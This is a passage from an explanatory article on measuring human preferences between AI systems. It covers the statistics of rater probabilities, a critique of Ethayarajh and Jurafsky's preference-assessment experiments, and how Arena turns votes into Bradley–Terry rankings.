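| Everyone is underconfident and moves halfway to 50% | 55.5% |
| Everyone is overconfident and moves halfway to the nearer end | 55.5% |

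Overconfidence and underconfidence lower the average by the same amount here. Underconfidence always moves the average towards 50%. Overconfidence, like deliberate exaggeration, moves it towards the share of raters who lean towards X, which is also 50% in this population. If 70% of raters had leaned towards X, overconfidence would have raised the average.

An evaluator should not simply delete answers of 50%, as the two rows about them show. If one in five raters in each group writes 50%, deleting those answers restores the correct average of 61%. But if only raters at 20% write 50%, perhaps because Y's plainer style appeals to people less comfortable with numbers, deleting their answers moves the average further from the correct figure, from 67% to 71%.

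X wins in every row because its true average is well above 50%. If the true average were 53%, answers 5 points too low would make Y the winner. Recruiting more raters would not help, because the average would still be 5 points too low.

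## From raters' answers to an estimate for a population

Errors that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out as the evaluator recruits more raters. Even if raters' answers are unbiased, the evaluator has answers from only a sample of people, each of whom read a sample of outputs, and needs to know how far the sample's average could be from the population preference probability.

### The average and its standard error

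Ethayarajh and Jurafsky average the raters' answers and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average differs from 0.5. The steps for n raters with answers q₁ to qₙ are as follows.

1. Calculate the average answer, q̄ = (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n.
2. Calculate the standard deviation s, which measures how widely the answers spread. Its square is the sum of the (qᵢ − q̄)² divided by n − 1.
3. Divide s by √n to get the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary if we repeated the study with new raters.
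4. Calculate t = (q̄ − 0.5)/(s/√n).

Suppose 90 raters give an average of 0.575, with s = 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√90 = 0.026, and t is about 2.8. If the population's average were exactly 0.5, a t at least this far from zero would occur about 0.6% of the time. This probability, the p-value, is below the usual 5% threshold, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the average is 0.5. A 95% confidence interval for the population's average runs from 0.52 to 0.63. The test works even though individual raters' answers don't follow a bell curve, because the average of 90 answers approximately follows one across repeated studies.

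Asking raters for probabilities also gives a more precise estimate than asking for verdicts. In the mixed population described earlier, with an average of 0.61, the variance between raters' probabilities was 0.089. If each rater instead gave a single verdict, picking X with her own probability, the randomness of those picks would add 0.149 to the variance. With 90 raters, the standard error would be 0.031 for probabilities and 0.051 for verdicts.

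### Testing several pairs

An evaluator who tests many pairs of systems will sometimes find a difference by chance. If a study tests five pairs, raters are evenly divided on each, and the tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply a correction by the statistician Sture Holm. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is no larger than that threshold, the result is significant, and the evaluator moves to the next p-value, reducing the divisor by one each time. When a p-value exceeds its threshold, the evaluator stops and treats that result and all later ones as not significant.

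| p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.0055 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| 0.200 | Not compared | No |

The second row is the example with 90 raters. The fourth p-value would have been significant in a study with only one pair. Under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.010, only the first two differences would have been significant. Both corrections keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are related, as they are when the same raters judge several pairs.

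### Why a non-significant result does not show indifference

Suppose only 20 raters give the same average of 0.575 with the same spread. The standard error rises to 0.056, t falls to 1.3, and the result is no longer significant. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.69, so the population might slightly prefer Y or strongly prefer X, and the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that people are indifferent.

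Studies need many raters to detect small preferences. If s is 0.25, an evaluator needs about 90 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a true average of 0.575, about 200 for 0.55 and about 1,200 for 0.52. According to simulations in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), many evaluations of machine-written text have been too small. The most common design at a major conference in 2019 used three raters for each of 100 items. Given the variation in most of the datasets, this design could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

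Medical researchers run equivalence trials to show that two treatments work equally well. *Trials to assess equivalence* (Jones, Jarvis and colleagues, 1996) gives the typical case of a new drug and an existing one for the same disease. An evaluator of AI systems could likewise decide in advance that any average between 0.45 and 0.55 is close enough to even, then check whether the entire 90% confidence interval lies in that range. With 90 raters and s = 0.25, the observed average would have to be between 0.494 and 0.506. With 360 raters, it could be anywhere from 0.472 to 0.528.

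### What n counts

In the formula for the standard error, n is the number of different people who answered. If 90 raters each read five outputs from both systems, they read 900 outputs, but n is still 90. Ten answers from one person reveal a lot about that person's taste but little about how taste varies in the population. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore advise against having a few talented raters provide most of the ratings, a practice that was common in language research.

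*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of a few raters. Three people scored the emojis that language models produced for 290 sentences. Differences in how generous the raters were accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, while differences between the models accounted for only 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku came third overall, but would have come first without one rater and last without another. Making the scores reliable by the usual standard would have taken 27 raters with the same 290 sentences, and no number of sentences would have been enough with only three raters.

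Evaluators can also overstate their certainty by ignoring that the same raters judge many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), p-values rose when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. On one dataset, the best number of raters for a reliable test rose from 40 to 100.

### Fresh outputs and shared outputs

Raters' answers also depend on which outputs they happen to read. Suppose the evaluator prepares k different sets of outputs and gives each set to the same number of raters. Then

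variance of the average = V_R/n + V_O/k.

V_R is the variance among raters who read the same set, and V_O is the variance between sets in the average answer the whole population would give. The true standard error is the square root of the total.

If every rater gets a fresh set of outputs, k equals n and the variance is (V_R + V_O)/n. The answers then differ because both the raters and the outputs differ, so s² estimates V_R + V_O, and s/√n accounts for both sources of variation. If every rater reads the same set, k is 1. The choice of outputs then shifts all the answers together, so s doesn't include the variation this choice causes, and recruiting more raters doesn't reduce that variation.

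To see the size of the effect, suppose V_R is 0.0525 and V_O is 0.01, which add up to 0.25², as in the earlier example. The table gives the true standard error.

| | 90 raters | 900 raters |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh set for each rater | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Nine sets, shared equally | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| One set for everyone | 0.103 | 0.100 |

If all raters got the same set, an evaluator who calculated the standard error as s/√n would get about 0.024 with 90 raters and 0.008 with 900. The second figure is less than a tenth of the true standard error.

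The problem is worst when raters have the same taste. In the earlier model where all raters agreed about quality and X had an advantage of 0.5, the answers differed only because raters had read different outputs. If they all read the same outputs for four prompts, they would all give the same answer, and the calculated standard error would be zero. But those outputs would have a 16% chance of making Y look better, in which case the evaluator would be completely confident in the wrong system.

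Psychologists have long had this problem with experiments in which people respond to a sample of words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that researchers who ignore the variation between words or faces often report effects that may not reappear with different ones. For *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found 63 in which the researchers clearly wanted to generalise beyond the stimuli they had used. They also reanalysed existing data and found that the standard method, which ignores variation between stimuli, had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets. They note that this method is correct when every participant gets a unique set of stimuli.

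Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's protocol meets this condition if the evaluator draws new prompts and outputs for each rater. Drawing from a small pool of saved outputs does not fully meet it, because many raters will read the same ones. Shared outputs are fine if the evaluator only wants to know about those outputs, for example when choosing between two finished sets of letters. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about the systems that wrote them can generate a fresh set for each rater, which costs little more and makes the simple standard error correct.

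### Why each rater should judge both systems

An evaluator could instead give X's outputs to one group of raters and Y's to another, then calculate how often a random score for X beats a random score for Y. This can reverse the result. Suppose rater 1 would give X a 2 and Y a 1, rater 2 would give X a 4 and Y a 3, and rater 3 would give X a 0 and Y a 5. Two of the three prefer X. The table shows the winner for every pairing of an X score with a Y score, in bold where both scores come from the same rater.

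| | Y scores 1 (rater 1) | Y scores 3 (rater 2) | Y scores 5 (rater 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X scores 2 (rater 1) | **X** | Y | Y |
| X scores 4 (rater 2) | X | **X** | Y |
| X scores 0 (rater 3) | Y | Y | **Y** |

X wins only three of the nine pairings. Rater 3 scored X below everyone's score for Y and scored Y above everyone's score for X, so her scores affect five of the nine pairings.

Rater 3 has the strongest preference, but that is a poor defense of this result, because the outcome of pairing scores from different people also depends on how harsh each rater is. If rater 3 added 5 to both of her scores, giving X 5 and Y 10, no one's preference would change, but X would win five of the nine pairings.

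Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (Hand, 1994) uses it as an example of answering the wrong question. Researchers who compare two medical treatments usually want to know whether a future subject will score higher under A or B. If they can give both treatments to each person without one affecting the other, they can estimate the answer directly. If they give each treatment to a separate group and use the common Wilcoxon test, they learn whether a random person on A tends to score higher than a different person on B. Hand showed that the probability of a higher score under A can be above a half in one of these comparisons and below a half in the other.

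Recent medical statistics papers still warn about the confusion. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a treatment greatly helps the 31% of patients who would otherwise do worst and slightly harms everyone else. Yet a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one 65% of the time. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) warns that comparisons between different patients can favour a treatment that benefits only a minority. *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) quotes a textbook that took a significant result of this kind as evidence that most of a physician's patients would be better off with the treatment.

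The two probabilities can differ only if a person's scores for X and Y are related, as scores from the same rater nearly always are. The probabilities are certain to favour the same system only under strong assumptions. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) mentions one such assumption, a constant effect, which for raters would mean that everyone scores X higher than Y by the same amount.

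Using separate groups can hide a clear preference even when it doesn't reverse it. In Huang and colleagues' second example, people's general levels vary enormously, and treatment adds a small constant amount to each person's score, apart from random error. For 76% of people, the treated score is higher than the untreated one, but a random treated person scores higher than a random untreated person only 50.6% of the time. Differences in harshness between raters would hide a preference for X in the same way.

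Evaluators can almost always show a rater both systems, whereas doctors often can't give a patient both treatments. SPA requires each rater to see both systems, because she compares them herself. An exception might be a month-long trial in which each customer uses one system. In that case, Even and Josse's remedy would be to compare each user of X with a very similar user of Y. This helps only if the recorded characteristics capture the differences that matter.

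### Weighting the sample to match a population

The standard error also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population. Suppose the 90 raters in the first example came from two age groups, with 63 younger people who averaged 0.65 and 27 older people who averaged 0.40. The overall average is (0.7 × 0.65) + (0.3 × 0.40) = 0.575. If only 40% of the system's users are younger and 60% are older, the population's average is

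(0.4 × 0.65) + (0.6 × 0.40) = 0.50.

The significant preference for X is real among people like those in the sample but disappears in the population the evaluator cares about. Adding more raters in the same 70/30 proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

The evaluator can correct the estimate by weighting each group's average by W, the group's share of the population. The variance of the weighted average is the sum of W²s²/n over the groups, where s is the standard deviation within a group and n is the number of raters in it. If s is 0.22 in both groups, the standard error is 0.028, slightly higher than before because the 27 older raters now count for 60% of the result.

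Weighting works only for characteristics the evaluator has recorded, and only if the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group. Older people who take online surveys may like different systems from older people who don't. Weighting also can't represent a group with no raters. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, whose raters were English speakers living in the United States, warn that these raters' preferences may not match those of everyone who uses text systems.

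The largest recent attempt to measure and correct for such differences is HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the project, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 language models. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The participant then picked the better model or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities.

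Rankings varied most with age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Newer models have replaced these, but there is no obvious reason why they should appeal equally to all ages. However, ranks can exaggerate differences in preference, because many lower-ranked models had almost indistinguishable scores.

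Petrova and colleagues ranked the AI models overall by fitting a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. It gives each AI model a general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then averaged the adjustments using census weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The adjustments add together, so the statistical model assumes that being young shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their ethnicity or politics. The study also doesn't adjust for education or income, and it doesn't cover other countries.

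Weighting scores in this way does not give the population preference probability. Suppose 40% of people would pick X 98% of the time and the other 60% would pick X 12% of the time. The population preference probability for X is 46%, which favors Y. If we convert each group's probability to a Bradley–Terry score difference, take the weighted average and convert back, we get about 60% for X. An evaluator who wants the population preference probability should calculate each group's probability first and then apply the weights.

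### Reporting the spread of answers

Undecided and divided populations can have the same average, so evaluators should report the spread of individual answers as well as the average and its standard error. A t-test against 50% can't replace the spread, because t can be larger when raters are less sure of their preferences. If half of 90 raters answer 55% and half answer 60%, the average is 57.5% and t is about 28, although no rater has a strong preference. If instead 52 raters are certain that they prefer X and 38 are certain that they prefer Y, the average is almost the same, at 57.8%, but t is only 1.5.

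The standard error alone doesn't show this difference, because it also depends on the number of raters. A chart of all the answers is best. If there is no room for one, the evaluator can report s and the shares of raters who answered below, at and above 50%, overall and for each group used in the weighting.

Some of the spread, V_O, comes from differences in the outputs that raters read. To estimate it, the evaluator can give each set of outputs to two raters instead of one and calculate the covariance between their answers, which measures how far the answers rise and fall together from set to set. In the earlier example, pairing the 90 raters would increase the true standard error only from 0.026 to 0.028. The rest of the spread, V_R, still combines differences in taste with differences in how raters use the probability scale.

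## What the two published tests found

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested SPA once on short stories and once on images, and published the results in December 2022. Only the story experiment compared SPA with ordinary ratings.

### The story experiment

Four of the five sets of stories in this experiment came from versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. From smallest to largest, these versions were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The fifth set came from people who had posted stories on Reddit in reply to the same prompts. The human stories tended to be longer, so the experimenters limited them to the length of the longest machine story for each prompt.

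The experimenters recruited 100 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received $5 for about 20 minutes of work. The experimenters dropped ten people who were not native English speakers or had taken part more than once, which left 90.

Each rater got five random prompts and read one story by each writer for each prompt, 25 stories in all. The raters knew that some writers were human and some were AI systems, but not which were which. They gave a probability for each of five pairs of writers, then rated the first story by each writer from 1 to 5.

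| Comparison | Expected result | SPA average | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada over human | Human preferred | 0.420 (10%) | −0.822 (1%) |
| Babbage over ada | Babbage preferred | 0.688 (1%) | +0.644 (1%) |
| Curie over babbage | Curie preferred | 0.630 (1%) | +0.322 (no) |
| Davinci over curie | Davinci preferred | 0.575 (1%) | +0.244 (no) |
| Human over davinci | No preference | 0.544 (no) | −0.389 (10%) |

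The brackets give the strictest level (10%, 5% or 1%) at which each result was significant after Holm's correction. "No" means the result was not significant even at 10%.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected raters to prefer larger versions of GPT-3 because larger versions write more coherent and creative text. They based their expectations for the human writer on an experiment in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), in which 780 people read five texts each and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. When the machine was GPT-2, an older and smaller model, people judged 62% of the stories correctly. When it was davinci, they judged 48% correctly, about the same as guessing. Ada is not much larger than GPT-2, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected raters to prefer the human to ada but to have no preference between the human and davinci.

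SPA matched all five of the experimenters' expectations, and the ratings matched two. The ratings favoured curie over babbage and davinci over curie, but not significantly. They also favoured davinci over the human writer, although the experimenters had expected no preference.

The paper is inconsistent about which rating comparisons were not significant. In the text, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that curie and babbage were not significantly preferred to the next smallest model. In their table, however, babbage's lead over ada is significant at the 1% level, and the two leads that are not significant are curie's over babbage and davinci's over curie. Their abstract also describes the difference between curie and davinci as not significant, so "babbage" in the text is probably a mistake for "davinci".

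### Five against two, or four against three

The score depends on the 10% significance level. At the more usual 5% level, SPA no longer shows a preference for the human over ada, so it matches four expectations. The ratings match three, because they no longer show the unexpected preference for davinci over the human. The score is also four to three at the 1% level.

One of SPA's matches is that it found no significant difference between the human and davinci, but any sufficiently imprecise method would also have found none. In the other comparisons, SPA found all four expected preferences at the 10% level and three at the 5% level, while the ratings found two at both levels. The ratings were more decisive than SPA, however, on the preference for the human over ada.

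The SPA result also does not show that raters were indifferent between the human and davinci. If Holm's correction covered the five SPA tests together, this result, which had the largest p-value and was not significant at the 10% level, must have had a t-statistic below about 1.66. The standard error was therefore at least 0.026, and the 95% confidence interval ran at least from 0.49 to 0.60. That interval contains 0.575, the average that counted as a clear preference for davinci over curie.

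There was also little reason to expect indifference. Clark and colleagues asked people whether a person or a machine had written a text, not whether they liked it. A reader may be unable to tell a person's story from a machine's and still prefer one of them. Clark and colleagues describe the human stories as the noisiest of their three sets of human texts, because they came from social media and weren't filtered for quality. Their study also tested the original davinci, while the 2022 experiment used a later version, davinci-002. Raters may actually have preferred davinci-002's stories, in which case the ratings were right.

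The same kind of calculation shows how much raters disagreed. The standard deviation of the answers must have been between about 0.33 and 0.38 for ada against the human, and at most 0.24 for davinci against curie. This difference explains why ada's average of 0.420, 8 points below 50%, was significant only at the 10% level, while davinci's, 7.5 points above 50%, was significant at the 1% level. Ada's average may well combine some raters who strongly preferred the human with others who strongly preferred ada.

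### Why the ratings test was not highly powered

If the ratings missed two real preferences, either ratings are a poor guide to preferences or the study had too few ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out too few ratings as the explanation, saying that the test's power was close to 1 at the observed effects. Power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if the true difference is a given size.

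Power calculated at the observed effect cannot be close to 1 here. The calculation assumes that the true difference equals the one the study found. If that difference were only just large enough to be significant, the results of repeated studies would scatter around the significance threshold and about half would exceed it, so the power would be about 50%. If the difference fell short of the threshold, fewer than half of the repeated studies would reach it, so the power would be below 50%.

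Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that the p-value completely determines this "observed power", so it cannot help anyone interpret a result. They note two minor exceptions in which observed power at the threshold exceeds 50%. In a two-sided test, it is very slightly higher because a repetition could also be significant in the opposite direction. It can also be higher when the test statistic has a very skewed distribution, but the distribution of the average of 90 rating differences should be close to a bell curve.

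We can estimate the power from the reported significance levels. If Holm's correction covered the five rating tests, the difference between a rater's scores for the human and for davinci had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the other pairs had the same spread, t is 1.9 for curie over babbage and 1.4 for davinci over curie. The observed power at the 5% level is about 47% for the first comparison and 30% for the second, even without a correction for multiple tests. A power of 99% would require a t of about 4.3.

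Confidence intervals are more informative. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for davinci's lead over curie runs from −0.09 to 0.58 points on the five-point scale, so the ratings were compatible with no lead and with a lead of more than half a point. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, recommends intervals for this reason. The paper compares two medical results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. One has an interval wide enough to include large effects in either direction, while the other's interval excludes any effect of practical importance.

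To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.244, the experimenters would have needed about 340 raters.

### Five stories against one

They could also have collected more ratings from each person. The raters based their probabilities on five stories by each writer but rated only one of the five. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain that rating all 25 stories would have been burdensome, and that one rating per writer gave both methods the same number of answers for each pair. But a probability based on five stories contains more information than a rating of one story, because a good writer's one rated story may happen to be poor.

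How much this matters depends on why the rating differences varied. Some of the variance came from the particular stories, and averaging over five stories would divide that part by five. The rest came from lasting differences in taste, which averaging would not reduce. The table shows what might have happened if the same 90 people had rated all the stories and the average differences had not changed.

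| | Standard deviation | t, curie over babbage | t, davinci over curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One story rated | 1.60 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Five stories rated, half of the variance from stories | 1.24 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Five stories rated, 80% of the variance from stories | 0.96 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

In both of the last two rows, the ratings would have shown all four expected preferences at the 10% level, but not the expected indifference between the human and davinci. SPA would probably have done worse if raters had read only one story by each writer, since answers tend to be closer to 50% when raters have read less.

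The experiment also used a five-point scale instead of the continuous one that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend, so its results cannot show whether SPA is better than improved ratings.

### Letters, question order and the threat of rejection

The writers' letters followed their expected quality, with ada as A, babbage as B, curie as C, davinci as D and the human as E. Four of the five questions asked for the chance that a writer was better than the one just before it in the alphabet, such as B than A. In the three comparisons between versions of GPT-3, the expected winner was therefore always named first and always had the later letter.

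A rater who tended to write numbers above 50% would have produced the expected results for these pairs without reading anything. If all the answers were 5 percentage points too high, the correct average for davinci over curie would be 0.525, which would not be significant. Only a much larger bias could explain babbage's average of 0.688. An upward bias would also mean that raters preferred the human over ada more strongly than their answers showed. Swapping the two writers in each question for half of the raters would have removed the problem.

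The warning that the experimenters would reject unusual answers may also have affected the results. On Mechanical Turk, people whose work is rejected lose their pay and have more trouble getting other work. Raters could not see one another's answers, but they could avoid extreme numbers or guess what most people would say. Either strategy makes the answers more alike, which reduces the standard error and makes a result look more certain than it is. With 90 raters and an average of 0.575, t is 2.4 if the standard deviation is 0.30, but 3.6 if conformity reduces it to 0.20.

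The experimenters don't seem to have carried out the threat, since unusual answers were not among their reasons for dropping people. The warning also applied to the ratings, but conforming was harder there because raters had different prompts. They could not easily guess how others would score a particular story, whereas everyone was judging the same five writers.

In a further analysis, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky kept only the raters whose probabilities agreed with their own ratings. The averages moved further in the expected directions, and the two researchers suggest that better filtering could make SPA more effective. However, this filter can strengthen a preference even if it doesn't identify careful raters. Suppose 60% of raters lean towards X in their probabilities, 60% give X the higher rating, and the two answers are unrelated. Then 36% of raters favour X on both and 16% favour Y on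 both, so 69% of those who pass the filter favour X. The results in the first table do not depend on this filter.

### The image experiment

The second experiment compared two versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, one given normal prompts and the other given scrambled prompts. Without relying on model size or an earlier study, there was good reason to expect raters to prefer the version with normal prompts. Raters saw 1, 2, 4 or 8 images from each system.

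The experimenters mainly wanted to find out how exposure affects raters' answers. The averages moved away from 50% as raters saw more images, except at m = 1, where raters were more certain than expected.

These raters may have failed to imagine how varied a system's images are, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suspect, or they may have answered the easier question of which image is better. A rater who has seen one image from each system can be sure of that answer while knowing very little about the systems. With two or more images from each, the question is more obviously about more than a single picture. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by asking some raters about the images and others about the systems. If both groups gave similar answers at m = 1, the raters asked about the systems would probably have been judging the images.

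Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recruited 60 raters, but the match between the two forms of the question is based on the answers of only the 29 who remained after filtering.

Some of the 31 raters lost, out of 60, may have been careful. In the earlier example, about 24% of careful raters failed the check that their two answers add up to no more than 110%. If they had to pass it on every pair, and their errors were independent, 42% would fail at least once with two pairs and 67% with four.

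The small number of remaining raters also limits what the experiment can show about exposure. Even if all 29 answered at a given value of m, a standard deviation of 0.25 would give a 95% interval of almost 10 points on either side of the average. In the earlier model with an advantage of 0.5, doubling the exposure from two to four or from four to eight raises the average by only about 8 points. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but provides little information about its size, and the surprising result at m = 1 could be partly due to chance.

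### Later use

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment or another study that uses SPA. The evidence for the method comes from one research team and 119 raters, 90 for the stories and 29 for the images. The stories were only a few sentences long, and the systems were far weaker than those of 2026. No one has tested whether raters can give useful probabilities after reading ten long research reports or working with two coding agents for an afternoon.

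Evaluators have continued to use other methods. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts. Raters made yes-or-no judgments in 26% of the papers, compared pairs in 22%, and used Likert scales in 22% and numeric scales in 21%. Some papers used more than one format. The survey has no separate category for probabilities about whole systems, and it does not cite the 2022 paper.

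One obstacle may be the number of raters SPA requires. Mei and colleagues found a median of three raters among the papers that reported the number. With three raters and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of an SPA average would be 0.14, so even an average of 0.70 would not be significant. None of the papers used a power calculation to choose the sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests. Cost is a less convincing explanation, at least for short texts, since the raters in the story experiment received only $500 in total.

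### A fairer comparison

A fair test of SPA against ratings would give both methods the same outputs and the same raters. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind between a standard method of marking and scoring translations and a new version of it. Each professional translator used both methods in random order, so that practice and fatigue would not favour either on average. The researchers included one translation twice to check whether translators scored it consistently, and repeated the evaluation with a second set of translators.

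For SPA, the experiment could work as follows.

1. Each rater reads five new stories from each of two systems. The evaluator assigns the letters at random and swaps the systems in the question for half of the raters.
2. The rater gives a probability for the systems and rates all ten stories on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the raters give the probability first, and the other half give the ratings first.
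3. The evaluator pays everyone who completes the task, and does not penalise unusual answers.
4. The rater then reads many more stories from both systems, perhaps fifty each, and says which system she prefers.

The last step is the most expensive, but without it the evaluator could not tell which method was right when the two disagreed. The methods can disagree even when exposure is equal. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), two people judged four systems' answers to 27 legal questions. One system received the best ratings, but the raters put a different one first when ranking the answers. With only two raters, this could easily be chance, and the study had no later choices that could show which result was more accurate.

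The evaluator can then compare each method's forecast with the raters' final choices. Suppose the SPA average for X is 60%, and 68% of the raters give X the higher average rating. If 59% of them choose X after reading the extra stories, SPA gave the better forecast for that pair. The result for one pair could be a coincidence, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test with many pairs, including some nearly equal in quality. Recording how long each method takes would also be useful, because a rater who doesn't have to score ten stories could use the time to read more of them before giving a probability.

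## Estimating the preference from votes on single outputs

An evaluator can also pool raters' votes on pairs of outputs into an output-level win rate, without asking raters about the systems themselves. This is far more common than SPA. The best-known example is Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

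### How Arena ranks models

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next vote. The rankings exclude votes from people who already knew the names when they voted. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) lists four possible results: a win for the first model, a win for the second, a tie, and "both bad".

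Arena then uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an AI model joins the leaderboard once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Public models usually have the same chance of selection, and when they don't, Arena reweights the votes to keep uneven selection from biasing the scores. Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

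Raw votes are affected by things other than the quality of the answers. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical model, which keeps the biases out of the scores.

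Some of Arena's rankings also adjust for the style of the answers, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that LMArena has published as open-source code. If people like X partly for its style, a style-adjusted score leaves out some of the reason they would choose X, so it doesn't estimate their overall preference.

Outside researchers have criticised how Arena treats unreleased models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which combined data on 2 million votes, found that a few companies could test many variants in private and release only the best. This inflates scores even if every vote is honest. If a company tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the highest win rate will be about 2.4 percentage points too high on average, by chance. Arena still allows companies to test several variants, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

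### Winning more votes without being the preferred system

Suppose X and Y each write 100 letters appealing against parking fines, and raters prefer X's letter 80 times. One of X's other 20 letters confesses to a crime the customer didn't commit. A company that sends a thousand letters a day would expect ten false confessions daily, and would probably reject X despite its 80% win rate.

The vote on that letter is one of X's 20 losses. The win rate would still be 80% if the letter had been only a little duller than Y's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to output-level votes because a system that tends to fail catastrophically can win more than half of the comparisons and still be less preferred.

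SPA would not reliably solve this problem. If one in a hundred of X's letters is disastrous, 95% of raters who read five of them will see no disastrous letter. A rater would need to read 299 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Ten thousand votes would include about a hundred disasters, but the voters would have no way to report how bad those letters were. An evaluator could add a button for marking an output as unusable and report how often people press it for each system. Arena's "both bad" option doesn't serve this purpose, because a voter who sees a disastrous answer beside a good one will vote for the good one.

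The win rate can also mislead when there are no disasters. Let vᵢ be the share of comparisons in which rater i picks X's output, and suppose each rater prefers the system whose outputs she picks more often. If all raters vote equally often, the pooled win rate is the average of vᵢ, but the share of raters who prefer X is the share with vᵢ above 50%.

| Raters | Win rate of X | Share who prefer X |
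|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks X's output 60% of the time | 60% | 100% |
| 60% always pick X's output, 40% always pick Y's | 60% | 60% |
| 40% always pick X's output, 60% pick it a third of the time | 60% | 40% |

An evaluator with only the pooled votes could not tell these populations apart, although most people in the last one prefer Y. Cai and Zheng's term "population preference" adds to the confusion because it refers to the win rate, which averages over both users and sampled outputs, rather than the probability that SPA estimates.

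### The case for votes

A voter judges two texts she has just read, so she doesn't have to imagine the ones she hasn't seen. She also doesn't need to understand probability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that some SPA raters may not understand it.

On Arena, people vote on answers to their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. The prompts are real requests, but they all come from visitors to one website. Until March 2026, Arena also accepted votes on videos from people who hadn't written the prompt.

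Votes also require little reading. An evaluator needs about 350 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 57.5%, so voters would read about 700 outputs in total. In the earlier calculation, detecting an SPA average of 57.5% took about 90 raters, who would read about 900 outputs in total if each read five from each system. The two percentages measure different things, but voting is not a wasteful way to collect information. Unlike an SPA average, the win rate does not change with exposure.

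A large open vote doesn't count people equally. Arena lets visitors vote as often as they like, so someone who casts fifty votes can have fifty times the influence of someone who casts one. An evaluator with enough votes from each person could calculate each person's win rate before averaging across people. The evaluator could then also see which population in the table the votes came from.

### The Bradley–Terry model

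The Bradley–Terry model gives X a score θ_X and Y a score θ_Y, and assumes that

probability that X's output wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y)).

X has a 50% chance of beating a system with the same score, a 73% chance if X's score is 1 higher and an 88% chance if it is 2 higher. The evaluator chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two systems, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(w/(1 − w)), where w is X's win rate, so an 80% win rate becomes a gap of 1.39. In this case, the model adds no information beyond the win rate.

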